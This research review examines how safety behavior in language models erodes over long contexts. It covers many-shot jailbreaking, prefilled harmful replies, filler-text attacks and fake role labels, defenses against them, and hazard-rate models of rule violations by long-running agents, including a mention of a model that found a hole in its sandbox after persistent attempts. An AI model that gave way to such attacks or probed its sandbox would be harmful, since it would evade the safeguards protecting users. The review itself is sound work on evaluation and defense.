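These 2024 results come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer tests, mostly on open models, find the same basic effect, but not in every model. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance with harmful requests rose with the share of harmful examples. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied even after 128 examples.

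### Why the change can be sudden

A smooth power law in log-probability can produce an abrupt change in behavior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating the model as if it were weighing evidence about which character to play.

Suppose there are two possibilities, the usual assistant and a psychopath. The odds of the second are its probability divided by the probability of the first. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the psychopath explains the examples. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

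log-odds afterward = prior log-odds + evidence.

An ideal reasoner who saw *N* equally informative examples would gain the same amount of evidence from each. Language models gain less and less. Following the power law, Bigelow and colleagues assume that example number *n* contributes an amount *A* *n*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives

*A* (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + *N*^(−α)) ≈ *A* *N*^(1 − α) / (1 − α).

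If γ stands for the constant *A*/(1 − α) and *b* for the prior log-odds, then

log-odds = *b* + γ *N*^(1 − α).

The probability of the bad character is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the log-odds are well below zero, passes 50 percent when they reach zero, and then flattens out near 100 percent. The crossover comes at

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1 − α)).

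Safety training makes *b* more negative. We can illustrate the effect with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which make the evidence equal to the square root of the number of examples. These values don't describe any particular model.

| Examples | Evidence | Prior log-odds −4 | Prior log-odds −8 | Prior log-odds −16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| 64 | 8 | 98% | 50% | 0.03% |
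| 144 | 12 | 99.97% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 16 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 50% |

Doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the crossover, from 16 to 64 to 256, but none of the three priors prevents it. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see the middle model misbehave less than 2 percent of the time and might well pass it, although its log-odds are already halfway to the crossover.

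In this account, enough examples will always make the harmful response likely, as long as γ is above zero and they fit in the context window. The power law allows one more exception, because a high floor *K* would cap the probability of that response however many examples there were.

### How well the account fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 examples and questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98. It was about as high for two other small models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

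The 0.98 measures how well the formula predicts behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity to push it toward or away from a persona, and the researchers fitted the formula at some strengths and tested it at others. A high score therefore means that the formula can fill in behavior at an unseen steering strength. It doesn't mean that someone could fit the formula on 10 examples and forecast what happens at 100, which is what a safety evaluator would want. The curves also tend to run from near zero to near one, so most reasonable S-shaped formulas would correlate strongly with them.

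The steering result is still informative because it comes from an intervention. Steering the model toward a persona shifted the whole curve left, so fewer examples were needed, and steering it away shifted the curve right. A change in the prior should have this effect if prior and evidence add. The effect held only over a limited range, and with very strong steering, answers approached 50/50 whatever the context contained.

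A constant push away from a bad persona is like a stronger prior, so enough examples should overcome it. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor on a model's position along their Assistant Axis, and that floor doesn't weaken as examples accumulate. If the examples act mainly through that direction in the model's internal activity, a floor might still work at lengths where a constant push would fail. Lu and colleagues didn't test it against hundreds of examples.

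Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a related formula in which every example counts equally, scaled by a fitted measure of how efficiently the model learns. They applied it to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Instruction tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior on unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the inferred probability of that behavior still rose to its maximum.

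Other formulas did about as well as the Bayesian law. On the seven real models, the average error, relative to the average probability being predicted, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for Anthropic's power law, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The choice of formula mattered more for forecasting. When they fitted each law to only the first 5 percent of the points from small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

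The formulas can't all be exactly right, because past the crossover the negative log-probability in Bigelow and colleagues' formula falls much faster than any power law allows. Over the few dozen to few hundred examples that researchers usually test, the curves are too close for the data to show which is better. An evaluator can more safely rely on the general pattern, in which resistance wears down steadily and behavior changes late, than on a predicted crossover at, say, 64 examples.

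### Skill with long contexts as a risk

The formula can be used to argue against treating length generalization as a warning sign. A model that loses track of the early part of a long context effectively sees fewer examples, and one that learns little from each example has a small γ. Improving the model's ability to keep track of the context or to learn from each example brings the crossover closer.

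Suppose two models both have α = 0.5, as before. The first has a prior log-odds of −8 and a γ of 1, so it crosses over at 64 examples. The second has had better safety training, which gives it a prior of −12, but it also learns from context twice as fast, with a γ of 2. Before any examples, the second model is about 55 times less likely to misbehave than the first, but it crosses over at only 36 examples. A short safety test and a test of long-context skill would both favor the second model, and neither would show that it is more vulnerable to a long run of bad examples.

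Some of the evidence supports this. The larger Claude 2.0 models had steeper slopes, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. Anthropic warned that if models use the same circuits to learn both bad behavior and useful things from context, it may be hard to prevent the bad learning without also impairing the useful learning.

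One weak point in this argument is that length generalization and in-context learning are different skills. Summing 32 digits tests whether a model can extend a procedure already stored in its weights. A model could do this poorly and still quickly learn a pattern from its prompt. The two skills overlap to the extent that both require the model to use distant tokens.

Even that overlap may be smaller than it looks. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in different orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last. Putting them first lowered it by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. If the nearest examples account for much of the effect, a model that handles distant text poorly could still be vulnerable.

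Later examples also have more influence when they are used as a defense. Anthropic put examples of refusals ahead of a context with 205 harmful examples, which cut the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that putting one fixed safe example at the end instead substantially reduced attack success in both open and commercial models. A formula that only counts examples can't explain such a large effect from one example. In Anthropic's test, warnings before and after the context cut the success rate to 2 percent, although a warning is an instruction as well as evidence.

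A model can also learn from its context without becoming less safe. When Dai and Patel began every example answer with "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B copied the word in 87 percent of its refusals. Gemma-4-31B adopted the examples' format almost only when it complied, as if deciding to refuse had stopped the rest of the context from influencing it. Because the two models differed this much, an evaluator may not be able to infer much about how fast a model learns to misbehave from how fast it learns in general.

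Learning from context can also make a model safer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, adding examples of an assistant helpfully answering harmless questions unrelated to safety reduced compliance with harmful requests. The examples had no clear effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and very slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B. Before the training stage that teaches a model to prefer some responses to others, OLMo did become more compliant with harmful requests as harmless examples accumulated. That stage seems to have separated being helpful in general from helping with harm.

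So a model that makes better use of long contexts may become more like whatever its context shows. It could become safer over an ordinary conversation full of good answers, and less safe over a context full of bad ones. An evaluator who pools the two kinds of context might find no relationship between long-context skill and erosion, even if the relationship is strong within each kind.

### Wrong sums that lead to more wrong sums

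A similar problem occurs in arithmetic, where researchers can check answers exactly and the context contains nothing dangerous. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

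They didn't stay that way. The best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model's accuracy per turn is a constant *p*, the number of turns it can complete without error half the time is

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*),

which is 69 turns at 99 percent accuracy. A model that starts out nearly perfect and fails within 15 turns has either a much lower accuracy than its first turn suggests or one that is getting worse. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns did fall as the runs continued.

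They then tested whether the length of the context or the mistakes in it caused the loss of accuracy. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any loss since the first turn must come from length. Any further loss when the history does contain errors comes from those errors, because the number of turns is the same. This second effect is self-conditioning, in which seeing its own past mistakes makes a model more likely to make new ones.

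Both effects were present. Bigger models had largely solved the length problem, at least up to 100 turns. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the proportion of errors in the history rose.

This experiment is the most useful of its kind for the question of prediction because it separates the two failures in the same models on the same task. The largest models would have passed a test with correct histories despite their remaining weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same cause, since in both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. A history full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total.

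Reasoning before answering did stop earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. When the researchers turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps wasn't enough, and asking them to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. Or the models may have treated each turn as new, because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the context and their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, which fits the second reason.

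Which reason is correct matters for safety. If the benefit comes from rewards for correct answers, a model that has had such rewards only for mathematics may still imitate bad conduct. If it comes from ignoring the past, the model may also ignore a user's rule or an earlier admission of harmful intent. GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted harmful examples well, is also a reasoning model, but Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it specifically to resist them. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, reasoning usually made models refuse fewer disguised harmful requests, so a method that keeps a running total accurate can't be assumed to preserve refusals.

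### A counter that keeps its mistake

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) breaks a long task into parts to see which one fails. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to add two numbers, say whether it had seen the record's code before, and write a counter that went up by one each time.

The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. The inserted text affected the addition of the two numbers far less, if at all.

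Dilution seems an unlikely explanation. The block appeared only in the current message, not in the history, so at step 100 it made the context only about 14 percent longer. Serval suggests that the block may have disturbed the layout of the prompt, but a follow-up designed to separate the effect of the block's form from that of its content was inconclusive.

Another follow-up tested what happens after a single error. Serval added 10 to one of the model's past counter values and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each later message included a reminder of the true value, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

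This is weaker evidence of self-conditioning than Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which past errors made *new* errors more likely. Here the task tells the model to carry the counter forward, so a model that correctly adds one to the previous value will keep the error. The counter does show how two causes can act in sequence. Irrelevant text causes the first mistake, and the model's own history then preserves it. If values ever erode this way, the event that starts the erosion and the process that sustains it would need separate tests.

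In the last follow-up, Serval inserted the irrelevant block before every record and tried several remedies over 200 steps. Without a remedy, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It never failed when given an exact reminder of its value each time, but it failed in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, and four recovered but later went wrong again.

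Restating important instructions often is a natural safety measure, but a developer who plans to protect a constraint this way should check what else the repetition changes. When Serval repeated the full rules of the task before every record, the model mishandled a repeated or new code within the first 25 steps in all eight runs on the main machine. Eight runs are few, and the mistake had nothing to do with values.

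The ledger also shows how a rising hazard rate can mislead. The rate of first errors in recognizing codes was about six times higher after step 200 than before. Part of this rise came from harder questions, because repeats after gaps of 150 or 300 steps could occur only late in a run and were harder to recognize than repeats after 5 or 40. At the shorter gaps, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early on, though it did mistake new codes for old ones more often. A safety test in which temptations become stronger toward the end of a run would have the same flaw.

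### When meaningless filler does as much harm

If erosion came only from learning bad behavior, harmless filler should have little effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, essays or meaningless imitation Latin, and then making one of 50 clearly harmful requests. In several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, the harmless and meaningless material weakened refusals as much as the harmful dialogues did, and sometimes more. Meaningless and repeated text weakened refusals less in Qwen 2.5 models.

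The number of examples also seemed to matter less than their total length. Kim and colleagues filled the same space with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success followed context length, and the number of examples mainly changed where the curve dipped. Under the power law, 16 times as many examples should make a large difference, so this result directly challenges the idea that models respond to the number of examples.

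Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in many-shot jailbreaking. If they are right, these attacks have more in common with failures of length generalization than the learning account implies, and a test on long sums might be somewhat useful after all.

The main reason for doubt is that in most of the experiments, the context opened with a hostile instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the models mostly resisted, though their resistance weakened near the maximum length. The filler therefore rarely acted alone. The hostile instruction was already pushing the models strongly toward harmful answers, and the filler could have worked by weakening whatever held that push back.

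The shape of the curves supports this reading. Under the hostile instruction, harmful answers were common at 512 to 1,024 tokens, became less common as the context grew, and then increased again near the limit. A steady loss of safety with length would not produce this dip. The added text may have diluted the hostile instruction at first, and refusals may have become less common near the limit for some other reason, such as unfamiliar positions. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and they acknowledge having little evidence about mechanisms.

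Kim and colleagues also used a different measure: they counted how often a model gave an answer that GPT-4o judged harmful, whereas Anthropic's law describes log-probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful responses became steadily more probable as examples accumulated, while the share of answers judged harmful stayed close to zero over most of the range. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that log-probability is misleading, partly because almost any text becomes more predictable in a longer context. The criticism is fair, but Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts the same pattern before the crossover, where a rise from 0.03 to 1.8 percent is a large change in log-odds but would be hard to see in 50 requests. Measuring the log-probability of harmful responses after harmless text of the same length would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

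The newer experiments by Dai and Patel, which include one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest the opposite. When they kept the total number of examples fixed, harmful compliance generally rose with the share of examples that were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful examples fixed and lengthened the context by adding harmless ones, compliance fell, whereas it should have risen if length were the main factor. They used no hostile instruction and tested 1,404 harmful requests, which makes their result a better guide to contexts in which nobody has told the model to abandon its rules.

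Their contexts were shorter, however. They held at most 128 examples of up to 2,000 characters each, so they can't have gone far beyond 60,000 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues saw refusals weaken most sharply near 128,000. Both results could be right if content determines the outcome in the middle of the context window and length determines it near the end. That would fit the abrupt changes in Grok 4 Fast beyond 50,000 tokens of padding, except that 50,000 tokens is far from the end of Grok's advertised window.

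Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, and the results may explain why their harmful examples had so little effect. In the untuned model, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as the learning account predicts. Tuning reversed this, making the model more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so the tuned model may have learned to treat a long series of harmful dialogues as a warning sign, which would be absent from harmless dialogues and imitation Latin.

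## Checking whether behavior trained at one length holds at greater lengths

If Meta's training taught Llama 3.1 to resist long series of harmful dialogues, it matters whether that resistance holds for series longer than any in the training. Refusing harmful requests is a learned behavior, so researchers can train it up to one length and test it at greater ones instead of relying on an analogy with arithmetic. Few have done so, and some results that look like such a test cover only lengths that the model had trained on.

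Experiments on small tasks such as arithmetic are still useful here because they show when training a model on long examples of one task improves its performance on another task that it was trained on only at short lengths.

### How one task extends another

Cai and colleagues found that a related 32-digit task could help with 16-digit addition, and that the same effect appeared in string and maze tasks. Each row of the table describes a small transformer trained on both tasks together.

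| Task trained short | Task or tasks trained long |
|---|---|
| Addition, 16 digits | Adding without carrying, and marking the carries, 32 digits |
| Addition, 16 digits | Subtraction, 32 digits |
| Addition, 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps, 16 digits |
| Copying a string, 16 characters | Finding what followed earlier copies of a substring, 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its letter case, 16 characters | Each operation separately, 32 characters |
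| Tracing a search through a maze, 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path, 64 nodes |

Training on the longer task could extend addition to 32 digits, the longest length in that task's training examples, but accuracy stayed low beyond that. The models had not learned to add numbers of arbitrary length.

Success also depended on the random seed. Each setup ran with five seeds on the same data, and only some of the resulting models did well on longer sums. Even within a single run, accuracy up to 16 digits improved quickly and stayed high while accuracy at 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling, so testing only short sums couldn't have shown which checkpoints worked on longer ones.

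Copying long numbers didn't help with addition, and reversing long strings didn't help with copying them. Among the tasks that did help, those closer to the target task helped more. Long sums without carrying helped addition more than marking the carries did, and both together helped more than either one.

With training lengths from 4 to 256 digits, transfer also worked best when the helping task was between half and twice as long as the main one. Cai and colleagues think that with a wider gap, the model overfits to the difference in length. This is discouraging for safety, because the usual safety example is hundreds of times shorter than the longest texts in training. A model might learn to work on documents when inputs are long and to consider refusing only when they are short, though this is a guess based on the lengths alone.

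Transfer was stronger with rotary position embeddings than with no position encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the opposite ranking when a model learned a single task. An architecture that does well on one test of length generalization can evidently do worse on another.

### Which heads the tasks share

To find out what transfers between tasks, Cai and colleagues replaced the output of each of a model's 36 attention heads with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell. This gave them a map of the heads each task depends on, and they compared the maps for two related tasks at successive checkpoints. As the maps became more alike, the short task's results on long inputs came closer to those of the long task. Similarity between the attention weights followed the same pattern in arithmetic but not in the string tasks.

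For addition paired with copying the first number, neither measure correlated with generalization. This is weak confirmation, because transfer never happened in this pair, so generalization probably varied little. All of this evidence is also correlational. A stronger test would disable the shared heads and check whether the model fails at long addition but can still do short addition.

The same transfer appeared in SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model that scored near zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning. Transfer again failed with the copying control. Cai and colleagues caution that all their tasks are simple and have a definite solution path, and they have no theory of when transfer occurs.

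If robustness to length transfers between tasks that use the same internal parts, a model's score on long addition should predict its refusals only where the two tasks share those parts. Some overlap is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that guardrails partly inherit the attention heads that look up unsafe text, and addition also requires a lookup to match each digit with its partner. But addition involves nothing like the decision to refuse. A test of finding relevant text in long documents therefore looks like a better proxy than addition, at least for whether a model spots the harmful passage.

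Researchers could check this with little effort before testing anything at greater lengths. In one model, they could make the same kind of map for refusing short harmful requests and for adding short numbers, then see how much the two maps overlap.

### Ten examples in training, thirty in the test

Anthropic fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers after up to 10 examples of an assistant misbehaving, then measured the probability of harmful answers after up to 30. The intercept rose and the slope hardly changed, as with ordinary safety training. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to 10 examples had the same result, even when these prompts made up half of the training mix.

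A higher intercept buys time. If the floor in the power law is zero, the number of examples needed to bring resistance down to a level *R* is

*n* = (*C*/*R*)^(1/α).

When α is 0.3, raising *C* by 20 percent increases *n* by about 84 percent, regardless of its starting value. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But Anthropic warns that an attacker can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other methods that lower the intercept again.

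In Anthropic's experiment, one power law describes the whole range, so bad examples kept eroding the model's resistance even between 1 and 10 examples, the range used in training. The training had not taught the model to ignore the examples at any length, so this was not a failure to extend a learned skill to greater lengths. A model trained on 16-digit sums does fail in that way, since it is nearly perfect up to 16 digits and then breaks down.

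### Forty-eight examples, all within the trained range

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, including attacks, ordinary conversations and number sequences. Each attack contained 8 to 49 examples of harmful answers or 8 to 65 of insults, and ended with the assistant behaving properly.

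After fine-tuning, resistance still fell slightly on one of the four test sets as examples accumulated, but it stayed level or rose on the other three. After 48 examples of insults, the original model responded appropriately only 3 or 4 percent of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model was also as good as the original at learning a harmless pattern from its context, so the side effect that Anthropic had feared didn't appear.

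But the tests used 0 to 48 examples, and the training had gone up to 49 for harmful answers and 65 for insults. The only test lengths outside the trained range were those below 8. Two of the test sets came from collections that the training hadn't used, so the experiment shows generalization to new content, but not to greater lengths. Similarly, a perfect score on 15-digit sums wouldn't show that a model trained on 16-digit sums can add 30-digit numbers.

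The two experiments also differ in too many ways for us to credit the longer training. For example, in half of Ackerman and Panickssery's training attacks, the fake dialogue used invented labels for the user and the assistant instead of the model's standard ones, as an attacker would have to do if the host stripped out the standard labels. They report that the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without such examples. To isolate the effect of length, someone would have to repeat the same training with maximums of, say, 10, 20 and 40 examples and test every version on several hundred.

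### The projection to 256 examples

On the test set where the slope was still negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at about 2⁸, or 256, examples, which they put at 32,000 tokens. They extrapolate the fitted line to an average negative log-probability of 1.0 per token, which they treat as the danger point.

The estimate of how many examples it takes to reach the danger point is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The danger point is zero on the logarithmic scale. The fitted line starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 each time the number of examples doubles, so it reaches zero after about nine doublings, or about 540 examples. Starting from the measured value at 48 examples instead gives about 320. The slope's margin of error, ±0.002, widens the range to roughly 200 to 2,200 examples.

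The danger point is also doubtful. When attackers had to use invented labels, the original model scored −0.06 after 48 examples, which is past the supposed danger point, yet it responded appropriately 99 percent of the time. If trouble began only at −0.06, the same line would reach that score only beyond 10,000 examples.

A more basic problem is the assumption that the line stays straight. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope could change with more examples, but they note that Anthropic saw no such change into the hundreds. The slope in Anthropic's models had not been flattened, though, so that result doesn't show whether a flattened slope stays flat. A model that has learned to ignore 49 bad examples could ignore up to about 49 and then start to follow them, much as models fail at addition past the lengths they were trained on, and a straight line would not predict that change.

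It was possible to test directly whether the trained behavior holds at greater lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on up to 128,000 tokens.

### Safety in the first few words

Even within a single reply, safety training can fail to affect the later parts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that.

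Whether a model refuses a harmful request seems to depend mostly on the first words of its reply. An untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of a set of dangerous requests, but only 2.1 percent when its replies were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that starts this way usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers while teaching the model little beyond how to begin a reply. Such training is less effective once a reply has begun badly. After five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained chat version of the same model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time, and after 40 tokens, 57 percent.

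Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate there. A model learns most from tokens it didn't expect. Once a refusal is under way, even an untuned model finds the rest predictable, so the later tokens have little to teach it. In the theorem, if the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the effect of a small change in the weights on its predictions there is at most

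*C*√(2ε),

where *C* is a constant (unrelated to the intercept). With ε at 0.02, the limit is a fifth of *C*. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, though, the probability of later tokens rose only to around 0.5. At that value the limit is *C* itself, which is too loose to rule out large updates. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data support only a softer version of their assumption.

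*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which position itself matters. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them get learning signals from the whole reply, while a late token contributes only its own signal. Qi and colleagues' remedy fits Lyu and colleagues' account somewhat better. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. A refusal at that point is unexpected, and a few hundred examples were enough to teach it. Harmful continuations fell to 2.8 percent after five harmful tokens and to 4.5 percent after 40.

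Those tests also stayed within the trained range of 100 tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later method that trains in stages, and its tests have the same limitation. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies, the method suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, but the measurements stopped at token 128.

### Trained to 100 tokens, tested at 500

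In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took models fine-tuned with Qi and colleagues' method and started the replies with much longer harmful text, up to thousands of tokens. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B refused about 90 percent of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, it refused 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

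If this version also trained on at most 100 tokens, as in the original recipe, this is the closest thing to a length-generalization test of a safety behavior. About half the refusals remained at five times the training length, which is better than the collapse usual in addition tasks but short of real robustness. Only 50 more steps of training, on harmless instructions, reduced refusals at 100 tokens from 90 to 10 percent.

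Two problems make the comparison hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a reply that turned harmless without using one. A longer harmful passage also gives the model a stronger example to imitate. To separate the effect of length from that of imitation, researchers could keep the harmful text at 100 tokens and lengthen the reply with harmless text.

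More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues found that signs of harm were still readable in the internal activity of models that had stopped refusing. They inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and trained a simple classifier on the model's activity at those markers, using the first 500 tokens of each reply. The classifier flagged nearly all harmful replies at up to 2,500 tokens, five times its training length, with few false alarms on harmless tasks. Activity at the last ordinary token indicated harm much less reliably.

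The markers also changed behavior. When the researchers inserted them after 500 harmful tokens and let Gemma-2-9B continue, it refused 79 to 94 percent of the time without extra training. Refusing seems to be tied to the start of a turn, where the model practiced it during safety training. As with Liang and colleagues' looped transformers, the model had the information but did not use it.

That cue recurs throughout a long conversation because every reply starts a new turn. Refusals confined to the first few tokens are therefore a poor explanation for erosion over many short messages, though they matter more when a single reply is very long.

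Having the model make a fresh decision before each reply may work better than training refusals to extend deeper into the reply. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text partway through a reply can turn it harmful even after a long refusal, and they propose training models to recover at any point. For conversations with several turns, *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the situation and commit to a decision before replying. The effect of training is strongest around that decision and fades afterward. Changing the decision by hand made the reply safer or less safe, so the decision controls what follows. But the model still has to assess the whole conversation, and its assessment may get worse as the conversation grows.

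### Long skills, short safety training

An equivalent test for context length is harder to find. Neither AprielGuard nor the 2024 LongSafety dataset provides a controlled comparison of trained and untrained lengths. Long safety data also takes a lot of work to make. For the benchmark *LongSafety*, crowd workers retrieved documents by hand and wrote or selected the safety instructions, and automating that work remains a goal.

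Long training data is much easier to produce for skills other than safety. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model for businesses, describes having another model write questions about fragments of long documents, then fine-tuning on sequences of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. It treats safety as a separate part of training. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) extends an 8-billion-parameter model's context window to up to 4 million tokens and leaves safety training to future work.

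Models like these already have most of the training needed for the missing experiment, which would use short examples for safety training and long ones for other tasks, then test whether the models behave safely at long lengths. Researchers would start with a model that can read long texts but has had no safety training. They would train every copy to make the same refusals and follow the same user constraints, using examples of at most 1,000 tokens. The copies would differ only in what they were trained to do at greater lengths.

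| Long practice | What better long-context safety would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; this copy is the baseline |
| Copying passages | Exposure to length is enough |
| Adding numbers | Addition and safe behavior share something that matters |
| Finding the one record that breaks a stated rule | Skill at finding relevant text carries over |
| Refusals and constraints themselves | The best result that long safety training can achieve |

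The long training examples should come in several lengths, starting at 2,000 tokens, because Cai and colleagues saw the best transfer within a factor of two. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million takes about ten doublings, and transfer may work at the first but vanish by the third. The test contexts should be longer than the longest training examples and include harmless requests, so that general confusion isn't mistaken for caution. Training should be repeated with at least five random seeds, since results in the arithmetic experiments varied a lot by chance.

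Before the long tests, the researchers would map which attention heads each practice task shares with refusing. If the tasks with the most overlap protected safety best, an evaluator could use the map to choose a proxy for long-context safety. If only long safety examples helped, evaluators would have to test safety directly at the lengths where people use the model.

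## Applying the tests to long agent runs

An agent on a long run may make thousands of decisions, many of which give it a chance to break a rule. If it breaks one late in the run, its behavior may have worsened over time, or it may have had the same small risk of breaking a rule at each opportunity. Only the first is erosion, so an evaluator has to rule out the second before looking for a cause of erosion.

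### More chances, or a higher risk each time

A constant hazard rate *h* means no erosion, but the chance of at least one violation still grows with the number of opportunities *n*, as 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 0.1 percent, that chance reaches 63 percent after 1,000 opportunities.

The formula for error-free turns in the running-total experiment extends to any chosen probability *s* of a clean run. With *p* = 1 − *h*, it becomes

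*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

When *p* is 99.9 percent, half of all runs are still clean after about 693 opportunities. A company that wants 95 percent of its runs to be clean has to stop them after 51 opportunities. Raising *p* from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the acceptable run ten times longer, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model completes. Their formula assumes that a model never corrects an error. This is fairly realistic for a deleted file, but it is a simplification for a running total, which a model could correct later.

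Length here means the number of opportunities, which can have little to do with the number of tokens. An agent can read a 300-page report without one chance to delete anything, while an agent tidying a folder gets a chance every few seconds. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple step isn't doing a long task. But the extra attempts still matter for safety. OpenAI's model found a hole in its sandbox because it kept trying for an hour.

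### When a violation becomes certain

If the hazard changes from one opportunity to the next, the probability of a clean run is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). Since 1 − *h* is never greater than exp(−*h*), this product is at most

exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)).

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the probability of avoiding a violation falls to zero. Shen and colleagues prove that this holds even when each hazard depends on everything the agent has done so far, as long as the hazards stay at or above some fixed series of numbers whose sum is infinite. Hazards that are merely above zero don't guarantee a violation, as the last row of this table shows.

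| Hazard at opportunity *k* | Sum of all hazards | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | Infinite | 37% after 1,000 opportunities, falling to zero |
| 1/(*k* + 1) | Infinite | 0.1% after 1,000 opportunities, falling to zero |
| 1/2ᵏ | 1 | Levels off at about 29% |

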